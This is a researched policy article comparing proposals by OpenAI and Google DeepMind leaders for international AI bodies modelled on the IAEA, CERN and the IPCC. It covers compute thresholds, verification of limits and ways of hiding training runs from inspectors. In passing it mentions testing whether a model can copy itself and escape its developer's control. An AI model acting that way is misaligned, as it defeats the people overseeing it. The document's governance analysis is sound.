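# Which international agency functions AI company leaders have called for

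## What the IAEA, CERN and the IPCC do, and what binding verification means

Since 2023, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have called for new international bodies to deal with artificial intelligence. They usually compare the body they want to an existing one, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), CERN or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the most powerful systems would eventually need something like an IAEA. The IAEA promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and the IPCC assesses climate science for governments.

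Comparisons to the IAEA, CERN and the IPCC are useful but loose, because the three institutions do very different work. The IAEA itself has two jobs with very different legal force, so "an IAEA for AI" could mean an office that publishes safety advice or inspectors who take inventory and report violations to the UN Security Council. Much of the argument about the companies' proposals depends on that difference. On one reading, the leaders favour audits, safety standards and compute thresholds (amounts of computation above which rules start to apply) but stop short of binding verification of limits. That would require a limit on what anyone may build and give outsiders a legal right to check that everyone stays within it.

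### The IAEA's two jobs

The first aim in the IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, is to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Article III then lists the agency's functions. Safety standards and safeguards are next to each other in that list and are easy to confuse.

Safety standards deal with accidents and radiation. The IAEA's overview page *Safety standards* describes three tiers: Fundamentals, which give the principles; Requirements, which a safe facility must meet; and Guides, which recommend ways of meeting them. The IAEA's *Safe use of nuclear technology* describes the standards, which include the Requirements, as "not legally binding on Member States", which may adopt them at their own discretion. The standards do bind the agency's own operations and projects that use its materials or help. Elsewhere, their force comes from national regulators. For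 example, *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that the regulator used them as a benchmark when it reviewed its own safety principles.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, a treaty on reactor safety, is also binding, but it works by peer review. According to the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022), each party submits a report every three years on how it meets its obligations, and the other parties read it and ask questions.

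IAEA safeguards are checks meant to keep nuclear material from being used in bombs. Under the agency's Statute alone they were close to voluntary, since the agency could apply them only to its own projects or where states asked for them. Article III.1 of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reproduces, obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept them. The recognised nuclear powers have no such duty. They offer a list of facilities, and the agency picks from it. This is an awkward precedent for AI, because any limit would most need to cover the states furthest ahead.

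IAEA verification is based on a model agreement known as INFCIRC/153, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online. The state keeps accounts of all its nuclear material in peaceful use, area by area, with measurements of what it receives, produces, ships and loses. It also gives the agency design information about its facilities. The agency takes its own measurements and compares them with the state's accounts. Between visits, it relies on containment and surveillance measures such as seals and cameras. For each area, the agency then reports how much material is unaccounted for over the period, with the margin of error.

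Article XII of the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" for the agency's own projects. Inspectors have less freedom under the INFCIRC/153 agreement, which lets a state object to a particular inspector, limits the agency to requesting the minimum information it needs, and requires it to protect industrial secrets.

The purpose of all this is the timely detection of the diversion of a "significant quantity". The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary, in its 2022 edition, defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The current values are:

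- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more);
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched below 20%.

The IAEA also bases "timely" on estimates of how long a state would need to make weapon components. It puts this at 7 to 10 days starting from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and 3 to 12 months starting from low-enriched uranium.

A state may legally own tonnes of plutonium. The significant quantity, 8 kg, is the size of a theft that inspections are supposed to catch. Physics alone does not determine the figure. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes a passage from the physicist Ed Lyman that traces the two uranium values to the agency's first glossary, published in 1980. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, analysts from the Natural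 Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, recall their argument that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. A compute threshold for AI would probably be disputed in the same way.

Accounting detects theft from a declared stock but cannot detect an undeclared plant. After undeclared material and activities came to light in some states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA started a programme in 1993 to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. That work led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol give the agency more information and wider access. Even so, the agency claims to offer only credible, not absolute, assurance.

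IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-country governing body. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board may also do this when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. This provision is strong because the agency does not have to prove diversion. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off assistance, ask for materials back and suspend membership rights, but harsher measures are up to the Security Council.

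About 182 countries had safeguards agreements with the IAEA as of 2024, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025). Safeguards provide a warning, and governments then have to decide what to do about it, as Iran's case shows. Security Council resolutions between 2006 and 2010 required Iran to cooperate with the agency and suspend enrichment, but Iran disregarded most of their provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Iran did accept restrictions under a negotiated deal in 2015. The Global Issues article reports that by June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was again telling the Board that Iran had repeatedly failed to give credible answers.

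### CERN builds, the IPCC assesses

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), European states jointly fund laboratories that they might not have built alone. Article II limits the organisation to building and running those laboratories and organising scientific cooperation around them. It must have no involvement in military work, and it must publish its results or make them generally available. Members contribute according to national income. Each has one vote on the council that approves programmes and budgets, but can lose it by falling far enough behind on contributions.

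CERN has no power over other laboratories. It cannot inspect them or stop a country from building a larger accelerator, and a member may withhold information from it on security grounds. A "CERN for AI" that copied CERN's convention would therefore add a public developer without restricting the existing ones. The publication rule would also need careful review, since some of what an advanced AI laboratory learns might be dangerous to publish.

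Under principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted and has since amended several times, the panel assesses the scientific, technical and socio-economic information on human-induced climate change, in reports that should be neutral on policy. It builds nothing, and it stressed in a statement summarised by the International Institute for Sustainable Development that it does no research. It works from published literature. Experts review the drafts, then governments review them and approve the summaries word by word. Where they cannot agree, the panel explains the differing views and records them on request.

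This is slow, but it makes the findings awkward for governments to disown later. The panel does not prescribe policy. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a chapter on how the IPCC sees itself, opens with the panel's description of its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

### Six functions and three questions

Take the names away and there are six things an international AI body could do:

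1. **Joint research.** States pool money and staff to build something together, as at CERN.
2. **Scientific assessment.** Experts and governments settle what the evidence shows, as in the IPCC.
3. **Standard-setting.** The body writes down how developers should build, test or use a system. The IAEA's safety standards are the model.
4. **Audit and testing.** Outsiders check whether a developer or its system meets a standard. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the IAEA's review services, which help states to implement safety rules.
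5. **Restriction of development or deployment.** Someone caps or forbids an activity, or requires a licence, meaning official permission before a developer builds or releases a system.
6. **Verification of limits.** Outsiders confirm that everyone keeps to the restriction, as IAEA safeguards do for nuclear material.

None of the three institutions has a general power to impose restrictions. Japan and Germany agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT, and the IAEA checks that they comply but did not impose the ban itself. People who call for an IAEA for AI tend to be thinking of its inspectors, but inspectors would have nothing to verify without a treaty that sets a limit.

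Company leaders have also drawn on other models, including the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, which Microsoft has cited, and FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, which is part of a 2026 plan by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. The list of functions applies to these bodies too, but it is little help in judging how binding a proposal would be. That requires three more questions, which are answered below for the existing arrangements.

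| Arrangement | Whom does it bind? | Is it compulsory? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safety standards | States that choose to adopt them, and operators through national law | No, outside the agency's own operations and projects | Whatever national law provides |
| IAEA safeguards under the NPT | States without nuclear weapons | Yes | Report to the Security Council; loss of assistance and membership rights |
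| CERN | Member states, which must pay their share | Only for states that join | Loss of vote for large arrears |
| IPCC | Nobody | No | Nothing |

Every binding entry in the table applies to states, but companies develop most frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). An international rule would therefore normally reach these companies through national law, and a proposal that doesn't cover national law omits most of the enforcement.

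It also matters who makes a statement. A chief executive's essay or interview is personal, and the company can ignore it. A position that the company publishes as its own policy, or files with a legislature, is better evidence of what it will accept. A research paper by company staff, however detailed, is weaker evidence than an official position because it may reflect only its authors' views, and those authors often include outside academics.

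### One training run, two sets of questions

The gap between an audit and the verification of a limit is easiest to see with numbers. Take a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Suppose a developer uses 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40% utilised for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The total is

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

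If a law set a compute threshold of 10^26, developers could legally cross it, but an auditor would then check the model. The auditor would ask whether the model passed its tests, for example on whether it helps people make biological weapons, and whether the developer ran those tests properly on the version it plans to release. If so, the release would go ahead. The same checks would apply to a training run ten times the size.

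Suppose instead that a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations. The test results would no longer matter, because the verifier would need to check whether the run was within the cap and whether there were other, undeclared runs.

Even the declared run is not simple to check, because the result depends on a utilisation figure that comes from the developer. At 40% utilisation the run is about 4% over the cap, and at 38% it is just under. The verifier therefore needs independent readings, much as the IAEA needs its own measurements of nuclear material.

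Undeclared runs are harder to check. If the developer owns 50,000 chips, the 20,000 that took no part in the declared run provide 2 million chip-days over the same period, enough at the same utilisation for a second run of about 7 × 10^25 operations. Those chips may have been serving customers or continuing the first run under another name. The verifier has to find out what they were doing, and also ask about chips that appear in nobody's accounts.

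The two checks can easily give different results, because a model that exceeds the cap may pass every test and one well under the cap may still be dangerous.

### What binding verification would take

Verification is binding when a party is legally required to let independent outsiders confirm that it keeps to a limit. Harack, Trager and colleagues worked out which AI agreements states could check in practice in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for work they want to keep secret.

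The study's approach centres on chips because they are physical objects and easier to control than data or algorithms. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but outsiders have no reliable way to see what it is computing. The state under inspection therefore has to cooperate, and it will worry about what else the inspectors might learn. Under one scheme in the study, states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build a shared data centre, which all sides have verified, to run checks on sensitive material without exposing it.

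Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They rate agreements to pool resources, the CERN function, as already verifiable. This gives a company leader a respectable reason to ask for joint research or audits now and caps later. A leader who wants verifiable caps in five years also has reason to support work on the verification hardware now, so whether they do is some evidence of their sincerity.

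*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that shows what full binding verification might look like. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race towards AI far more capable than people. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The run in the example is a hundred times larger than the limit, and its cluster would pass the limit in about 23 hours. Two models already in public use, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, are also above it, at roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations.

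The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip similar to the one in the example, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation they would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so one hidden cluster of the permitted size poses little threat. But a hundred such clusters working together would take 18 days, if training can be spread across sites as easily as Harack and colleagues assume.

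Much of the plan is therefore about finding chips. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and looking for existing ones through mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence services and challenge inspections. Better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation, so the treaty would also restrict some AI research, which goes well beyond anything the IAEA does.

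Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if states put it in place today. This seems at odds with the conclusion of Harack and colleagues, even though Scher co-wrote both works. Much of the difference is probably in how intrusive the inspections would be. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips from the start, while in the Oxford-led study Harack and colleagues look for checks that states could accept even around their most secret work. Scher and colleagues concede that their version would risk leaking sensitive information and would give up America's lead in AI, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

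## OpenAI: an authority like the IAEA for the most powerful systems

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known of these proposals in May 2023, in two parts. On 16 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee how he would regulate AI at home. On 22 May he and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described an international authority in a post on the company's website. The post is short and vague in places, but the testimony helps to show what they probably meant.

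### The Senate testimony

During the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman gave three, according to the rush transcript in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He would create an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He would write safety standards consisting of tests a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. He would also require audits by independent experts, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

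These rules cover standards, audits and licensing, but they don't limit how capable a model can be. A company that passed the tests could train a model ten times larger and apply again. Licensing would still have given the agency serious power. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that the agency should be able to put a company out of business, Altman replied that it clearly should.

Altman was less definite about which models would need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set was an amount of training compute, which would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named persuading or manipulating people and helping to create new biological agents.

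The persuasion example fits poorly with Altman's other testimony. He had told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and not for the abilities of current models. But a persuasion test might have covered models already on sale, since earlier in the hearing he had called manipulation by AI models one of his greatest concerns, with an election a year away.

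Altman asked for somewhat less in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for models above the threshold. The choice between the two matters because licensing would let the government refuse permission for a model, while registration would only inform it that the model exists. At the international level, he suggested only that policymakers consider how to apply licensing globally and examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms".

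Altman went further in person. Asked by Senator Dick Durbin how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad, he said the United States should lead but that "we do need something global", and he cited the IAEA as a precedent. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because of the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive chips and American power over the companies.

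Altman later told Graham that the answer did not have to be a world organisation, as long as some set of controls had global effect. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that other countries would accept American standards to keep getting the chips. That arrangement would differ from IAEA safeguards, which rest on treaties and agreements signed by states. It would also last only as long as other countries needed the chips.

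Senator Josh Hawley then raised an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model. Altman rejected a "calendar clock pause". He preferred audits, safety standards and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He did expect developers to sometimes find something they didn't understand and need to pause, but he didn't say who would decide that.

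### What the authority could do

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three OpenAI founders discuss superintelligence, which would go beyond AGI, and call it conceivable that AI will exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They write that the world is "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. They list five powers for this authority and indicate with "etc." that the list is incomplete.

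| Power in OpenAI's post | What it would probably mean for a developer | Does the IAEA have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Inspectors examine the model, and perhaps the computers it runs on | Yes, for nuclear material, where agreements with states allow it |
| Require audits | Outside experts must check the developer's work | No; states ask for its safety reviews |
| Test for compliance with safety standards | The model has to pass set tests | Only for its own operations and projects that use its help |
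| Restrict the degree of deployment | The authority can block a release or confine it to certain users | No |
| Place restrictions on levels of security | The developer must guard its models against theft to a set standard | No; it advises states on security |

On paper, the authority OpenAI proposed would be stronger than the IAEA. Its audits and safety standards would be compulsory, whereas the IAEA only recommends safety standards to its members. It looks more like a national nuclear regulator with worldwide jurisdiction.

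The restrictions apply to deployment, however, and the clause would not stop anyone from training a model. This is a weakness if some of the danger comes before release. Altman's own example of a test is whether a model can copy itself and escape, which could happen in the developer's data centre before the model is released.

The founders suggest tracking compute and energy use, which would help an agency find the efforts that cross the threshold. The training run in the earlier example used 30,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the run needs a steady 42 megawatts. That is roughly what 35,000 American homes use, so a power company would notice it.

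OpenAI also proposes that companies first agree voluntarily to adopt parts of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries then put the requirements into effect. This would let companies start without waiting for a treaty. But a company can drop a voluntary commitment when a rival refuses to make the same one, so the scheme would depend heavily on how soon governments acted.

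The founders want the agency to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to let countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. This seems sensible, since governments with completely different views on censorship could still agree that they do not want to lose control of an AI system.

Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The founders thought the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies. The authority would therefore not have covered anything OpenAI was selling at the time, including GPT-4.

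The same was true of OpenAI's competitors. The founders justified this by saying that rules for much weaker systems would dilute attention to the dangerous ones. At the Senate hearing, Altman had said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. The AI researcher Gary Marcus agreed and warned against rules so heavy that only the big companies could meet them. Exempting small developers addresses Marcus's concern, but a threshold above every existing model also postpones the whole system until someone builds a model that crosses it.

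### A limit on the growth of capability

Before the IAEA clause, in the part of the post that least fits the usual reading, the founders write that the leading developers need some degree of coordination, and they give two examples. Major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join. This resembles CERN, except that it would absorb existing laboratories rather than add a new one. Alternatively, "we could collectively agree" to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier to a certain rate per year, with the backing of the new organisation.

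The second example is a limit in the full sense, because a developer could pass every safety test and still break the agreement by improving too fast. If the organisation's "backing power" includes checking whether developers keep to the agreed rate, the founders were describing verification of limits. They wrote this a few days after Altman told Hawley that he preferred standards to a pause.

The passage is better evidence of the company's position than a remark in an interview, because it appears on OpenAI's own website over the names of three of its founders. But they introduce the limit as one of many possible ways to coordinate, and they do not say that OpenAI would accept it or work for it. It is also unclear who "we" refers to. An agreement among companies alone would involve competitors jointly holding back their products, which might require an exemption from competition law, while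 an agreement among governments would require something like a treaty.

A growth limit would also be harder to administer than a fixed cap on training runs, because it requires measuring capability. Suppose the parties adopt a standard set of tests and allow the best score to rise by 10 points a year. The organisation would have to test each developer's strongest unreleased model, since a company could keep its best system for internal use. But the organisation could test a model only once it existed, and by then the developer might already have broken the limit.

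Limiting the growth of training compute instead would let inspectors act earlier, but compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability. Suppose the agreement lets the largest training run double every year, and better algorithms also double what developers get from each unit of compute every year. Effective compute then grows fourfold a year and is 64 times higher after three years, although the agreement appears to allow only an eightfold increase. To hold effective growth to a doubling each year, the parties would have to freeze the size of the runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty addresses this by also restricting some AI research, a step OpenAI's founders do not mention.

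### What the founders left out

The founders called the post their "initial thinking", so it would be unfair to expect the detail of a draft treaty. But it leaves so much unspecified that two people could both support the proposal and want quite different institutions.

OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold, either in compute or in capability. Quartz pointed out at the time that it was unclear which models would escape regulation. Everything else in the scheme depends on the threshold. A low one would give the regulator many systems to oversee, while a high one might leave it with none for years.

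The post also proposes no legal basis for the authority. The IAEA was set up by its Statute, and its compulsory inspections are based on the NPT. OpenAI's founders do not say whether they want a treaty, a UN agency or an agreement among willing countries. Nor do they say who would govern the body or how it would get the right to enter a data centre. They want strong public oversight and democratic decisions about the bounds within which AI operates, but admit they don't yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

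The proposal also omits the duties of states. The authority would act on "efforts", a word that covers companies but could also cover government laboratories or military programmes. Taken literally, "any effort" is broader than the NPT, which does not require the recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, and would put international inspectors at the most secret American and Chinese projects. Perhaps the founders meant this, but they may have been thinking only of companies like their own.

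The post also contains no sanctions, and the founders do not say what their authority would do if a developer or a country refused to let it in. The IAEA can at least report a state to the Security Council. Altman had accepted in the Senate that a national agency should be able to withdraw a licence, and an international body could in principle ask national regulators to do this.

### The argument against stopping

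The founders end the post by explaining why OpenAI is building such a dangerous technology. They expect it to do good, and they think it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop superintelligence, because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls each year, the number of developers is growing quickly and it is part of the technological path the world is already on. They write that stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

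This is a serious argument. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a halt, more or less concede its first half, since their draft treaty depends on intrusive tracking and inspection of chips. They disagree with OpenAI about whether a halt is worth that intrusion.

But the argument also counts against OpenAI's own growth limit. A developer that secretly exceeds an agreed rate of progress is as hard to find as one that ignores a ban, and both agreements become harder to police if falling costs bring in more developers each year. The founders could answer that a growth limit would tempt fewer people to cheat than a ban would, because it lets everybody continue and applies only to the few developers at the frontier. That may well be right for a few years, but the cheaper training they predict would later let many more developers reach whatever level the agreement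 allowed the leaders.

### Is the nuclear comparison workable?

The simplest objection to an IAEA for AI is that software is easy to copy. If somebody steals 8 kg of plutonium, an accountant can find the shortfall, but a stolen AI model leaves no shortfall because the original stays where it was. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. The IAEA can ask for nuclear material back, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a file.

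AI also has no close equivalent of fissile material. Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither has many everyday uses. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, but companies use enormous numbers of these for ordinary business, and the same chip can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Durbin also said at the Senate hearing that, at least in the United States, the government had controlled nuclear technology from the start. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to assert authority over work that private companies had already begun.

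The reply is that large-scale training needs physical resources that an agency can track. Altman made this case to Durbin, citing the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive processors, and the post adds energy use. The reply is fairly good for training the largest models, because a cluster of 30,000 chips is hard to hide and the chips have to come from a few suppliers.

Tracking computing power works much less well once training is over. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a thief doesn't need a large data centre. This is probably the best reason for giving the authority power over security, although the founders do not explain it in those terms. If inspectors cannot recover a stolen model, they have to make sure beforehand that developers guard it properly.

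Compute tracking also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves each year, a model that took 10^26 operations would need only 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and watching more developers, as Altman implied when he told Ossoff that the threshold would need to change. An agency could also track a data centre without knowing what it computes, and Harack and colleagues thought the ability to know that was still about five years away. The founders claimed only that tracking gave them "some hope" of making the idea practical.

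Other doubts concern the IAEA itself. Quartz noted that North Korea had expelled IAEA inspectors and left the agency, and that Yukiya Amano, then its head, said in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal named the IAEA among the agencies for which "you can think of five failures" for every success. He told the witnesses that their companies would outmaneuver any new regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise. A well-funded agency could hire experts, but it would compete for them with the companies it inspected.

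### How Altman's wording changed

Altman repeated the IAEA comparison in the United Arab Emirates on 6 June 2023, during his world tour. He spoke of existential risk and suggested a similar agency to oversee AI, according to an Associated Press article on Euronews (2023). He repeated the call by video link to a summit in Dubai in February 2024, according to Newsday (2024).

Altman also suggested to the Dubai audience that the Emirates could be a contained place to test AI and could later lead the world on rules to limit its use (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*). Nine months earlier, he had told the Senate that the United States should go first.

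By May 2024 Altman was describing an agency with a narrower role. DailyAI's *Sam Altman says international agency should monitor AI models* reports that he said on the *All-In* podcast that he would like an international agency to look at the most powerful systems and ensure "reasonable safety testing". He expected systems capable of serious global harm to arrive well within decades, and he compared the oversight they would need to that of nuclear weapons and synthetic biology. He kept the 2023 post's call for audits and testing, but the quoted remarks do not mention its restrictions on deployment, security levels or limit on growth. A podcast answer is weak evidence that he had given these up, but it does show that testing came to mind first.

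Altman said he wanted an agency because, if legislators wrote detailed rules into law, "in 12 months, it will all be written wrong", according to Windows Central. He cited aircraft regulation as an example of how to handle something that can kill many people. The comparison suggests powers beyond testing, because aviation regulators can also ground planes.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier call for a licensing agency. Altman could reply that he had always meant licences for future systems, not current ones. But the 2023 post relied on individual countries to implement the international agency's requirements before the agency existed, and the rule he opposed in 2025 would have been a natural start.

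*AI progress and recommendations*, which OpenAI published under its own name in November 2025, proposes no international agency. OpenAI asks the leading developers to agree on shared safety principles, exchange research and find ways to reduce the race between them. It wants most of today's systems to face minimal additional regulation.

OpenAI expects ordinary regulation to achieve little for superintelligence. It proposes instead that companies work closely with the executive branches of several countries and with their safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, on subjects including bioterrorism and AI that improves itself. The proposal still includes standards and some form of testing, which companies and friendly governments would work out together, but it no longer includes inspection rights or the power to restrict deployment.

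OpenAI still raised the possibility of slowing development across the whole field. It wrote that safety research could inform a global decision about whether to do so as the field approaches systems that can improve themselves. It also said that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it. OpenAI did not specify in either statement who would make or enforce the decision.

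Altman raised the IAEA comparison again on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said that the world "may need something like an IAEA for international coordination of AI", especially one that could respond rapidly to changing circumstances. He also said that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and that safeguards were urgently needed.

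The Delhi wording is looser than that of 2023. It describes a body that the world "may need", where the earlier wording described an authority that developers "will need" to answer to. "Coordination" could mean anything from a telephone line between governments to an agreed halt. The emphasis on speed is new and fits poorly with the IAEA, which was about four decades old before it had the protocol that lets inspectors look properly for undeclared activities. If Altman wants a body that can react within weeks, he needs a different model, or an IAEA with standing powers that its members have never given it.

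Altman was more specific that June, three months before he addressed the UN Security Council. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company had long believed there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. They wrote that one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society can keep up. One reason they gave was that commercial and national competition is hard for anyone to escape alone.

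This is the closest that OpenAI's leaders have come to repeating the growth-rate option. It is stronger than the 2023 version in that the ability to slow development is now a purpose of the organisation rather than one of two examples. But a yearly limit would apply all the time, whereas Altman and Pachocki want development to be slowed "when needed", which is weaker, and they do not say who would judge the need or what would happen to a developer that carried on. In the same essay, they restate OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher and expect that AI may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They explain that safety research needs AI's help too, but an organisation set up to slow frontier development would have to deal with this kind of project.

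OpenAI's practical work in 2026 has been on standards and measurement. It helped found the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says will turn international standards into practical assessments. In September, OpenAI said that the law should require it and other companies to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. An international body would need such reports to decide when to slow development, and it would need the right to check them, since OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary.

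## Google DeepMind: four kinds of institution, and a CERN for the last steps to AGI

Seven weeks after OpenAI's founders called for an authority like the IAEA, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published a longer study of what international bodies could do about AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions, only one of which might check compliance with the rules. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has more often called for a bolder plan, in which the world's best scientists would take the last steps to AGI together in an organisation like CERN.

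### Who wrote the paper

Three of the eleven authors, including Lewis Ho, worked at Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto did contract work for OpenAI. The other six came from universities and research institutes. They included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager of Oxford, who later co-wrote the verification study by Harack and colleagues.

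Google DeepMind announced the paper on its own website, but that doesn't make it company policy. In the announcement, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) presents the paper as research and hopes it will contribute to a wider conversation. The authors do not claim in their conclusion to have found the most promising set of institutions. The paper shows which options the company was willing to publish, but does not commit Google to accept an inspection or share a model.

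### Three institutions that would not regulate

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international bodies might perform, from safety research to control of the "inputs" to AI, such as chips and data. They group these functions into four institutions, though existing organisations could take on some of the work.

Their **Commission on Frontier AI** would do roughly what the IPCC does for climate change. Experts would assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and try to reach conclusions that governments accept. The paper's other precedents are IPBES, which does similar work on biodiversity, and the panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. The case for such a commission is that governments may have to act together before any harm occurs, which they are unlikely to do while experts disagree about whether there is a danger.

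The commission would have much less to assess than the IPCC does. Ho and colleagues note that the latest IPCC assessment at the time had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. A commission might have to organise conferences and publish research agendas to get the evidence it needed. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, those experts would also have no well-established science to help them resist political pressure. Ho and colleagues think the aim is worthwhile in most circumstances but doubt that a broadly representative commission would reach a consensus. They suggest that smaller, less formal panels might keep up with AI better. Later that year, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt also proposed a panel like the IPCC.

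The **Frontier AI Collaborative** would bring advanced AI to people whom the market serves badly, for example because no company has built a good model in their language. Governments and companies would jointly buy or develop systems and distribute them, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, funds immunisation in poor countries. The authors also suggest, more tentatively, that access could be a reward for countries that accept stricter regulation or restrict their military AI. They cite two nuclear precedents for this, the IAEA's fuel bank and an Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War.

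Ho and colleagues see two problems with this. Access to a model does little for a country without reliable internet service or trained staff, and it is unclear whether AI would help such a country more than other aid would. The technology could also spread to people who would misuse it. The collaborative might use its systems for defense, such as repairing security flaws in power grids, but a model that finds such flaws is also useful to an attacker. Ho and colleagues consider excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, which would protect the technology but leave out the states whose restraint probably matters most.

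The paper's proposed **AI Safety Project** is modeled on CERN and on ITER, the international nuclear fusion experiment. It would study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse, using its own engineers and computing power and access to the leading companies' models. Unlike CERN and ITER, it could include companies and civil society as full participants. The authors expect the American and British governments and the AI laboratories to lead it at first.

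A project like this might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, although joint appointments would help. The companies might also refuse to share their models, since a visiting scientist could copy a model's parameters or use its answers to train an imitation. Ho and colleagues think careful rules on access would reduce this risk. Researchers who design safety tests can often use a model as a customer would. Those who study its inner workings need the parameters, but might be able to use an older model.

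### The body that might monitor compliance

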